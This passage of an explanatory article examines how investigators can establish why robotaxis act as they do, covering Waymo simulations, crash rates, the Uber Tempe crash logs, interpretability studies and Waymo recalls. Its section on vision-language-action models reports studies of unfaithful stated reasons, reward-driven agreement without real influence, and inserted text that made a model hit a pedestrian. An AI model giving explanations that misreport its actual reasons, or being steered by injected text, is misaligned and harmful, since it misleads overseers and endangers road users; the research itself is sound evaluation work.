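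The theory behind ReD is active inference, which treats behavior as an attempt to minimize surprise. A driver can do this by acting in advance. If a parked truck might be hiding a pedestrian, slowing down reduces the chance of a surprise and gives the driver time to find out whether someone is there. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a computational model of how drivers adapt to uncertainty.

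ReD improves on NIEON for the Santa Monica question. Waymo states that ReD can model a driver who anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict at all, so it could in principle estimate how fast a careful human would have driven past the queue. The June post does not apply it to that collision. ReD would also introduce a new difficulty, because its estimate would depend on how likely the modeled driver thinks a child is to appear. That driver would hardly slow down if they thought it very unlikely, and might creep past if they thought it fairly likely.

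Waymo has released research code for the model under a noncommercial license that permits research and benchmarking. Outsiders can therefore test how much such assumptions change the result, but they would still need data from the car to re-run a particular event.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also used counterfactual simulation on crashes that did not involve its cars. Fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate reliably is estimated to require over 10 billion miles of driving. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) therefore simulated the Waymo Driver in place of human drivers in fatal crashes that had already happened.

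The researchers collected records of fatal crashes from 2008 through 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running its service, and reconstructed how the vehicles had moved before impact in 72 crashes. They then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one driver with the Waymo Driver. In 52 simulations, it replaced the initiator, the person whose unexpected move led to the crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to deal with that move.

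The Waymo Driver avoided every crash when it took the initiator's place. This is a limited achievement because initiators make mistakes such as ignoring a traffic signal or failing to yield, and police had reported that many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired. Software that obeys traffic law and cannot be impaired by alcohol will seldom make the same mistakes. The test also could not reveal mistakes peculiar to software unless they were relevant to one of the 72 crashes. It would have missed a habit of driving past stopped school buses, for example, if none of the crashes involved a school bus.

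The responder results are more informative. The Waymo Driver avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% had much the same outcome, and in all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

These results compare the software with the people who crashed, some of whom were drunk. In a follow-up study, Scanlon and colleagues made a harder comparison, with the simulated human driver NIEON. They used the 16 responder simulations in which the Waymo Driver had entered a conflict and might have avoided a collision by acting urgently. The Waymo Driver prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%. NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

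A margin of two crashes is small. The results also suggest that much of the software's advantage over the original drivers comes from constantly monitoring the road, since an attentive human at the same speed would have prevented most of the same crashes.

Together, the two studies support Koopman's point about speed and caution. The Waymo Driver avoided a crash in 32 of the 39 responder simulations (82%). It avoided 12 of these crashes by urgent braking or steering. That leaves 20 that it avoided without getting into a conflict, through ordinary choices such as how fast to drive and how much room to leave. In Waymo's own simulations, then, most of the avoided crashes were avoided through choices that a comparison with NIEON leaves out.

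The researchers listed several limits to the first study. Each simulation produced one outcome and did not account for errors in the reconstruction or variation in the software's performance. The reconstructions depended on police data. The sample was small and came from one city, and the crashes may not resemble those that driverless cars would have if such cars were common. The researchers warned readers not to treat the results as a full estimate of safety.

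Waymo employed all six people who wrote the first study and all four who wrote the second, and nobody outside the company could repeat the simulations without its software. SAE International lists the follow-up as Scanlon and colleagues (2026), but Waymo's own copy dates from 2022, so the figures describe software that is now several years old.

### Why crash rates answer a different question

Simulating one incident estimates what would have happened on one street at one moment. A fleet's crash rate is based on real crashes over millions of miles and is compared with human drivers' rate in the same places. This comparison doesn't require a model of a human's response time. It also reflects everything the software does, including its choice of speed, because a car that habitually drove too fast past schools would hit more people. But it can't be used to judge whether the car in Santa Monica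 drove well that morning.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, from nearly 50 million miles of driving. The federal crash records in the study end in December 2024, over a year before the Santa Monica collision.

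The average combines very different results from different cities. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports newer figures from Waymo for Los Angeles County. The company counted no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 67 million miles, and it would have expected human drivers to have 11 crashes with serious injuries over that distance. Experts told the newspaper that robotaxis have mostly driven in mild weather and limited conditions, and skeptics said that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents.

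The main criticism is that human drivers are too low a standard, as Ren Fitzgerald argues in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a system can be much safer than that average and still drive worse than a careful person in some situations. Fitzgerald also points out that crash counts omit dangerous acts that don't end in a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an emergency vehicle.

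School drop-offs are such a small share of all driving that even a serious weakness there would barely change the overall rate. Finding that weakness would require a separate rate for school zones. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has driven through a school zone, but the answer is blank in the public copy of the company's reply.

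## What can logs establish about why the car acted?

Crash rates and modeled human drivers help people judge how well a robotaxi drove, but they don't explain why it drove that way. For an explanation, investigators turn to the car's log, and they need to keep three questions apart:

- What did the car do?
- Which intermediate outputs came before the action?
- Which of those outputs caused it?

Video and the log usually show what the car did, and the log can also show which outputs came before the action if the operator recorded them. But the log rarely establishes the cause, because it includes both outputs that affected the action and outputs that didn't. To find the cause, investigators need either the design rule that connects an output to the action or an experiment.

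### One stop, four possible causes

When a robotaxi stops in a lane that looks clear on video, several possible causes would look the same in the footage. The software may have predicted that a man on the sidewalk would step into the road, or mistaken a sticker on a parked truck for a stop sign. The map may have listed the lane as closed, or a remote agent may have advised the car to wait.

| Suspected cause | Log entry to look for | What to change in a re-run |
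|---|---|---|
| Predicted crossing | A "pedestrian" with a predicted path across the lane | Delete the man |
| Misread sign | A "stop sign" at the position of the truck | Delete the sticker |
| Map restriction | A closure in the map version on the car | Open the lane |
| Remote advice | A message to wait, sent before the car braked | Withhold the message |

Sometimes the log is enough to rule out a cause or identify a likely one. If the agent's message arrived after the car began braking, it cannot have caused the braking. If the log has only one of the four entries, whatever that entry records is the most likely cause. On a busy street, however, the log may well have two or three, which makes the cause harder to identify.

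Engineers can choose between possible explanations for a stop with a removal test, a counterfactual simulation that runs the same software with one suspected factor taken out. If the car no longer stops, the stop depended on that factor. If it still stops, something else was enough to stop it.

A factor can matter even if removing it alone doesn't change what the car does. Suppose the man's predicted crossing and the map restriction would each have stopped the car. The car would still stop if we removed only the man or opened only the lane, so an investigator who tested one change at a time could wrongly rule out both factors. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a simulated car crashes on a track full of obstacles. Obstacles 5 and 6, together with either 1 or 3, are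 enough to reproduce the crash. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacle 1 has the same effect, but removing both does.

Here, a sufficient explanation is a minimal set of factors that reproduces a failure, and a necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal prevents it. For the stopped robotaxi, the map restriction and the predicted crossing are each sufficient explanations, but the necessary explanation contains both. If an engineer fixed only the map, the predicted crossing would still make the car stop in the same place.

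Testing combinations of obstacles takes many simulation runs, because 19 obstacles can be present or absent in over 500,000 combinations. With 15 to 19 obstacles, a guided search by Yaacov and colleagues needed between 52 and 2,305 runs to find a necessary explanation, depending on the track.

Outsiders can seldom run even one of these tests themselves. They would need the exact software version, the full sensor data and a simulator that can run the two together, and operators treat most of this as confidential. The method treats the driving system as a black box, so investigators would not need to read the code. An operator could therefore run altered scenes that investigators submit and send back the resulting trajectories, but the investigators would have to trust that the operator had used the right version. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber re-ran the scene itself with newer software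 and told investigators the result.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's log.

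| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
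| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never labeled her a pedestrian and never predicted that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from its past positions, or tracking history, and from a goal that depended on the object's label. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other" and treated it as stationary.

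The software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever it changed her label. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it relabeled her from "other" to "vehicle" and, with no history, predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had some history under the new label, but it combined this with the goal it assigned to vehicles and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The label then changed again and the software discarded that history too, while she kept walking toward the Volvo's lane.

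At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. At 1.2 seconds it detected an emergency, but apparently for the wrong reason. It had just relabeled her as a bicycle in the Volvo's lane, so it predicted that she would travel along that lane.

Even then the car did not brake hard. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up too abruptly, the software withheld braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The operator began steering 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph.

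The log contains a plan, made 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection. Without that entry, the Volvo's drop from 44.8 to 40.5 mph as it approached the pedestrian could easily be misread as late braking for her. Because of a communication delay, however, NTSB could not tell whether the gentle slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

The video also made the road look darker than it was. She becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found the road much brighter. In a police test there, an officer driving the Volvo could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

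### What the log could not show

The table shows that the labels changed and the predictions were wrong, but not the rules that produced them. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes those rules, based on information about the system's design. The software discarded an object's tracking history each time it relabeled the object, and it did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labeling that person a pedestrian.

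The group behind that report consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and an adviser from Volvo. Uber also supplied the data summary and the playback that investigators used to build the timeline. The speeds matched those in Volvo's recording modules, but investigators couldn't check the labels and predicted paths against Volvo's data because its pedestrian detection was switched off.

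| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labeled her a pedestrian | Log |
| The Volvo was slowing for a turn | Log |
| A new label erased the tracking history | Design information |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no crossing goal | Design information |
| Uber delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms | Uber's statement |
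| Test operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks | Interviews |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed video of the operators | Interviews |
| The operator was looking down and was not using the car's tablet | Camera and tablet data |

Interviews showed that Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times and that the company trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. NTSB could therefore conclude that the design gap reflected Uber's failure to manage a risk it should have anticipated. The log could not have supported that conclusion because it does not record what the company knew.

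But interviews can also be wrong. The operator told investigators she was using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction during the last 19 minutes. The cabin camera showed her looking toward the bottom of the center console for about five of the last six seconds. A streaming service's records showed a television program playing on her account for the whole trip.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The software failures in the log are only part of the official explanation. To weigh them against the operator's failure, the NTSB had to judge what the software and the operator were each supposed to do.

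### Which fault mattered?

The NTSB gives three reasons why the software mispredicted her path. It didn't recognize her as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history, and it couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Adding that goal alone probably wouldn't have helped, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Keeping her tracking history could have helped regardless of how the software classified her.

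It is still unclear why the label kept changing. The factual part of NTSB's final report says the software failed to label her a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not account for such crossings. The analysis treats the mislabeling as a separate failure and states that the software could identify pedestrians. Although this crash is unusually well documented, the published table lists each label but not why the software assigned it.

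Removing only the one-second delay would have changed little, because the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent. Based on the logged speeds, the Volvo was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking then as hard as its limits allowed, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, because Uber let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second. With the limit of 20 m/s² each second that Uber adopted afterward, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates ignore the extra fraction of a second she would have had to walk clear.

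Uber re-ran the crash data with its September 2018 software. It reported that this version would have recognized the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking over 4 seconds before it and avoided the crash. This is useful evidence about the new version, but it doesn't show which change would have prevented the crash, because according to NTSB the software contained the relevant fixes "as well as other changes".

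Volvo ran a cleaner experiment, which changed one identifiable thing, the SUV's standard emergency braking, and gave a range of results. Uber had disabled that braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking active, in 20 versions that varied the woman's walking speed and angle. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favors Volvo's system, but it supports the NTSB's finding that disabling the braking had removed a layer of protection.

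### When learned models replace readable rules

Uber's rule about tracking history was bad, but people could read it and tell that the software would have trouble with anyone whose label kept changing. A model like Waymo's learns much of its behavior from data, so there may be no written rule to find.

The removal test doesn't depend on readable rules, so it still works on such a model, but removing an object becomes harder. In Waymo's design, deleting a pedestrian's box from the list of objects could leave traces of her in the embeddings. Engineers would have to erase her from the camera, lidar and radar data, and those edits might themselves change how the car drives. The result would also apply only to that scene, whereas a rule applies to every scene where the car uses it.

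Many researchers have instead tried reading a model's attention weights, which takes less computation. These weights are numbers inside a transformer, a common type of neural network, that set how much information it takes from each part of its input. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested whether the object with the most attention caused the decision. They used PlanT 2.0, a research planner that receives a list of nearby objects and outputs a path and speed. In over 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured how much the plan changed.

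First they had to decide how large a change in the plan counted. Listing the same objects in a different order could alter the plan, so they set thresholds higher than 99% of the changes caused by reordering. An object counted as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s or moved the path by more than 1.5 m on average.

On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, the best attention method found that object 98.3% of the time. At intersections, this fell to about 85%. When two objects were relevant, the method found about 48% of them. With a stricter setting, chosen to reduce false alarms, only 18.5% to 52.0% of the objects it flagged were relevant, depending on the type of road and the number of objects flagged. In one intersection scene, the method flagged the car directly ahead, which was irrelevant, and missed the car crossing the planner's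 path.

The researchers suggest that the planner learned to concentrate on the car ahead by imitating a rule-based driver during training. That car usually is the one that matters on a simple road, which would explain the high score there. Their reference method, which removes objects one at a time, is also imperfect because it misses cases in which either of two objects would have been enough to cause the decision, the problem that Yaacov and colleagues describe. Still, the results are poor enough that an operator should not highlight an object in a composite rendering as the reason for a stop just because it received the most attention.

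### Reading a model's internal state

Researchers can also look for recognizable concepts among a model's internal numbers. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite those numbers as a combination of "features", only some of which are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for one thing, such as a car ahead or a yellow lane marking. Researchers can then run a removal test inside the model by turning a feature off and seeing whether the plan changes.

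*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied this method to two research planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS gives each possible trajectory separate scores for things like progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. A feature that responded to a car close ahead also influenced the traffic-light score. The planner had probably learned to treat a car close ahead as a sign of a nearby traffic light or intersection, since they often occur together. If such a planner stopped behind another car at a red light, the plausible explanation that it stopped because the light was red could be partly false.

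They also switched off three features in GTRS, one of which seemed to harm several scores. The planner's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, so these features affected its choices. It also became more cautious, and its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The unmodified planner had scored 0.524 overall, so inserting the autoencoder had already changed its driving somewhat. An investigator using this method would be studying a slightly different planner from the one in the crash. The researchers add that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible.

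In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a small planner on Waymo's public data, using a single front camera, and studied its internal features. Groups of features revealed the planned direction (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives that direction as an input, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The camera image alone accounted for only 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combination with the route instruction and the car's recent motion accounted for another 18.5%.

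Their experiments with edited images are closer to what an investigator would need. When they changed a green light to red in one scene and kept the other inputs the same, the plan changed from driving forward to stopping. They then tested whether the features that responded to such edits also controlled braking. They compared each feature's response to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian with the change in braking when they turned that feature up. The directions matched in 61% of cases, against about half expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.172. The activation of a feature when a pedestrian appears is therefore weak evidence that the planner braked because of the pedestrian.

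Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect image edits could have distorted these results. They also tested only single plans, so the car's actions never affected what the camera recorded next. All three studies used research planners, and a robotaxi with several kinds of sensors and a separate validation layer would be harder to analyze.

Some researchers are trying to turn such experiments into explanations that people can read. *AXIS*, the system in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), uses a language model and counterfactual simulations to explain vehicles' behavior. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests a driving model with questions such as whether it could have kept going if a parked truck had drifted half a lane toward it. The model must also give the path it would have taken, so anyone can check whether its answer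 matches that path.

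## Can a driving model's own stated reasons be believed?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and outputs both a path for the car and an explanation, such as "slowing because a vehicle is merging". Video can confirm that a vehicle was merging, but not that the car slowed because of it, since the car might have slowed for a red light farther on.

### How the text comes about

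Explanations of this kind began as captions that a model writes for driving that has already happened. A 2018 dataset called BDD-X paired driving videos with reasons that people had written for the car's actions, and researchers trained models to produce similar sentences. Such a caption can't have influenced the car's actions, so it is at best an informed guess about the reasons for them, like a passenger's opinion about why the driver braked.

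Later models, such as Wayve's LINGO-2, produce text and a path together. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some designs in which both come from the same visual features but the path doesn't depend on the text. The two will often agree anyway because they share those features.

Other models generate the text first and then plan the path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that EMMA, which Waymo researchers published in 2024, writes a four-part rationale before it outputs a path. Unlike a caption, a reason that comes first could have influenced the path. But the planner usually also receives the camera images and the car's recent motion, so it may make little use of the text.

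Developers can also train a model so that its text and path agree. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 (2025) and Alpamayo 1.5 (2026) both give a one-sentence reason before the path, and NVIDIA trained the newer model further to make the two match. This kind of training should make agreement more common but less informative, because a model can earn the reward by writing sentences that predict what the planner would do anyway. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore call agreement necessary but not sufficient. A model's explanation can match its path perfectly even if the model computed the path without using the text.

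### Research models and Waymo's fleet

EMMA is a research model. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) describes it as an adaptation of Gemini that turns camera images and navigation instructions into a path. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vanhoucke) reports its results on academic benchmarks. By contrast, Waymo describes the vision-language model in its fleet's software as a source of "hints" for the rest of the system.

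A diagram Waymo showed at the MLSys conference in 2026 includes "Semantics, rationales & text tokens" in its Foundation Model, so the large model may well produce written reasons. In its public descriptions, Waymo doesn't say whether the smaller student models in its cars also produce them, whether the car's path depends on them, or whether the logs keep them. A student could learn to drive like the large model without using the same reasons. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a faster model may keep the better driving that comes from training on written reasoning but lose the faithfulness. Asking the in-car Gemini assistant wouldn't answer these questions, since it is separate from the driving system.

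The experiments below use research models and general-purpose models. They show how reliable a model's stated reasons can be, but they don't test any commercial robotaxi.

### Testing a stated reason

Researchers have three main ways to test whether such text is faithful. For the merging vehicle, they would work like this:

- Change the stated reason. They keep the images the same, replace the sentence with "keeping speed because the lane is clear", and check whether the path changes. If it doesn't, the content of the sentence had little to do with the car slowing.
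- Remove the named object. They erase the merging vehicle from the images and run the model again, a version of the removal test that engineers use with logs. If the vehicle was the reason, the text and the path should both change.
- Compare the text with the action. They check whether the car slowed at all. A mismatch shows that the sentence misdescribes the action, but a match doesn't show that the reason is right.

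Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, applied these tests to four VLAs, using 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 driving events from another, PhysicalAI-AV. Any edit to a sentence can shift the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each sentence, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

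effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. The table gives it as a percentage of the shift the researchers measured when they blanked the model's cameras. It also shows how often the unedited path went left or right as the text stated.

| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Path went the stated way |
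|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | About zero | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | About zero | 71 of 155 |

Rewriting the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", never had more than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car with no camera images has lost nearly everything it needs. In Alpamayo 1.5, the rewritten decision still moved the end of the path about 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, which could matter a great deal beside a parked truck. The AutoVLA result is more concerning because deleting the text had more effect than rewriting the decision. Its planner seems to need some text in that position but to make little use of the meaning.

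The last column nearly reverses the order of the models. AutoVLA's path almost always went the way its text stated, although changing the text had little effect. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to a rewritten decision, yet its path went the stated way about as often as a coin toss would predict. Part of that mismatch may come from the measurement, because the researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) points out that following a curve can look like a lane change if one ignores the lane. For example, a car that nudges left in a lane bending right may well end up on the right.

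### Agreement without influence

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found a similar split in the CARLA simulator. They checked whether each model sped up, slowed down or held its speed as its text called for, and ORION's text generally matched its actions better than Alpamayo's did. They then took a passage that had made ORION brake and inserted it when the road was empty. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 m on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by almost as much, 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m.

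ORION's text therefore affected how the car drove, but not through its meaning. This fits ORION's design, in which the planner receives a compressed summary from the language model instead of the written sentence. The text and the action presumably matched so well because both were based on the same images.

Alpamayo 1.5 behaved much more like a model that uses its reasons. When the researchers inserted text describing a car ahead when the road was empty, it drove 20.1 m less than usual in 5.9 seconds. When they placed a pedestrian near the curb and kept inserting text saying the road was clear and the car should accelerate, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It always stopped when they left its text alone. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, it hit them in three of four trials with the inserted text. The inserted text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the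 lane, apparently because the obstacle was so obvious.

The text a driving model produces is a good explanation of the car's actions only if that text steers the car, but then an error in the text can cause a crash.

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real driving, so CARLA's artificial images were unfamiliar to it, and the researchers expect that this made the text more influential than it would be on a real road. In a test on a single real scene, *CausalDriveBench* found that contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path. The two results are compatible if the model relies on its text mainly when the images are unclear. Whether its stated reason is faithful could then change within a few seconds.

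### Does the reason depend on the scene?

A reason can influence the path and still have little to do with what is on the road. The object-removal results are partly encouraging on this point. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that the model had named, such as a stopped truck, in 104 to 164 cases for each of three models. The new text never cited the missing object, but the path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of an entering vehicle, while the path stayed about the same. The researchers do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

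A model can also reason correctly and still plan the wrong action. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a case in which researchers added a small sideways offset to a model's text input. The model's written reasoning stayed correct, but its path veered off dangerously. In another scene, the model correctly wrote that the light was red and that it needed to wait, but it still planned to move.

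*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested counterfactual reasoning, in which a model first writes what would have prevented an accident and then chooses an action. Oh and Lee trained five vision-language models on accident videos, with and without this step, to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the step raised the share of correct answers from 21.7% to 45.7% when the right choice was to stop, but lowered it from 59.3% to 45.1% when the right choice was to keep speed. The model seems to have become more cautious overall without getting much better at recognizing when caution was necessary.

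Oh and Lee's masking test supports this reading. When they hid an object that had caused the accident, the models changed their decisions about as often as when they hid an irrelevant one. People changed theirs only when the hidden object was a cause. The models' visual attention also stayed much the same with the extra step, but this is weaker evidence because attention is an unreliable guide to what caused a decision. The models chose from three actions and did not plan a path, so the result may not fully apply to a VLA.

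### Asking a model what it would have done

An investigator might want to ask a model, for example, whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. *CausalDriveBench* put 7,285 questions about causes and alternatives to 13 models, using real street scenes from the public dataset nuScenes. The best model, a general-purpose one not built for driving, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four models scored below chance, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%. The researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong, which may have lowered some scores.

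How well a model answered these questions was also almost unrelated to how well it planned a path, with a correlation of only −0.1 between its answers and its path errors. When the researchers asked for a new path to suit the changed scene, many models overreacted or kept roughly to the original one. So even a correct answer to "would you have stopped?" is poor evidence that the car would have stopped.

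### What the text is good for

Written reasons may improve driving even when they are poor explanations. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found that Alpamayo R1's path error was 11.8% lower on average when the model wrote out its reason than when they cut the text off after one token (a word or part of a word). They acknowledge that the cutoff may have changed more than the reasoning. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) reports up to 17.6% better path accuracy from a model that checks its planned action before carrying it out. Oh and Lee suspect that some of these kinds of gains come from caution, because models with this training make fewer sideways maneuvers, which are rare in the test data.

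Writing out more reasoning can also make a planner perform worse. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) reports that a planner scored 77.87% when it wrote out its reasoning for every scene and 80.14% when it did so only for scenes that seemed to need it. In one simple scene, the full reasoning described a risk that didn't exist and led to an unnecessary cautious maneuver.

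Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after further training. The driving paths often improved even when the stated reasons stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not evidence that the stated reasons are true.

The text is more promising as a warning that the model's path may have shifted. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog and lighting changes to 1,996 driving scenarios. When Alpamayo R1's text changed, its path moved 5.3 times as far as when the text stayed the same. This doesn't show that the text caused the path to change, since the altered images could have disturbed both, but the text could still serve as a warning if it wasn't the cause.

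Yu and colleagues tested a similar idea by examining 150 sentences from Alpamayo 1.5 and the paths planned with them. They judged 50 of the sentences unreliable, mostly because the images did not support them. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai was referring to this kind of error when he told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 did not match the planned path, which leaves 74 of the 150, about half, that were reliable and matched it. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the proportion could be quite different in ordinary driving.

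Among those 100 cases, 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. An engineer could reasonably use mismatches to decide which drives to review first, but they wouldn't be enough on their own, because the automatic checks often raised false alarms and some unsafe paths matched their text.

A separate model can also judge the action without relying on the driving model's account. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model judge 1,275 combinations of scene and action by comparing them with examples of ordinary driving and past crash reports. With this material, the model recognized 53% of reasonable actions, up from 24%, but only 50% of unsafe ones, down from 72%. Such a judgment might help investigators decide whether a maneuver was sensible, but it would not explain why the car made it.

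For an investigator, a sentence like "slowing because a vehicle is merging" is mainly useful for suggesting what to look for in the video and what to remove in a re-run. Human testimony needs checking too, as the operator's did in the Tempe case, but engineers can put a model back in the same moment many times and change the reason it gives, which they can't do with a human witness. They would need to know whether the model produced the sentence during the drive, because a reason it gives in answer to a later question is only a description added afterward.

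A driving model may not put its reasoning into words. Xiaomi's *DriveFoundry* (2026), a system for driver assistance, not robotaxis, passes intermediate results between its parts as internal numbers because writing out the reasoning takes time and can lose information. If a robotaxi operator used a similar design and wanted an explanation in words, the model would have to produce it separately, so investigators would have a description of the decision rather than the reasoning that led to it.

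## Did fixes based on the company's stated causes work?

Researchers can test a driving model's written reason by changing the reason and running the model again. A software recall provides a similar test on public roads. The operator states a cause, changes the software or its operating rules, and sends the cars back out. If the stated cause is right and complete, and the change removes it, the behavior that led to the recall should stop. Outsiders can check whether it does without seeing logs or code.

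Three of Waymo's recalls allow this kind of check. In each case, its cars repeated the behavior after the first remedy.

| Recall | Behavior | Remedy in place | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | Driving past stopped school buses | November 17, 2025 | More passed buses, including one in Austin on January 12, 2026 |
| 26E026 | Driving into flooded lanes | April 20, 2026 (interim) | Cars entered flooded streets in May |
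| 26E035 | Driving into freeway work zones | June 29, 2026 | 11 closed-lane events between October 1 and November 9 |

### What a failed fix can prove

Suppose a fleet illegally passes 20 school buses a month. In 15 cases the car wrongly concludes that it is blocking the bus, and in 5 it fails to detect the flashing lights. The operator finds the first cause, describes it accurately and fixes it. The cars still illegally pass 5 buses a month, or 10 if the fleet doubles. Anyone who hears about these later violations could easily conclude that the operator's explanation was false, even though it was correct for 15 of the original 20.

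A repeat can therefore have several explanations. An investigator with the logs and the software could usually tell them apart.

| Why the behavior came back | Log of a later event | Re-run of an original event with only the fix added |
|---|---|---|
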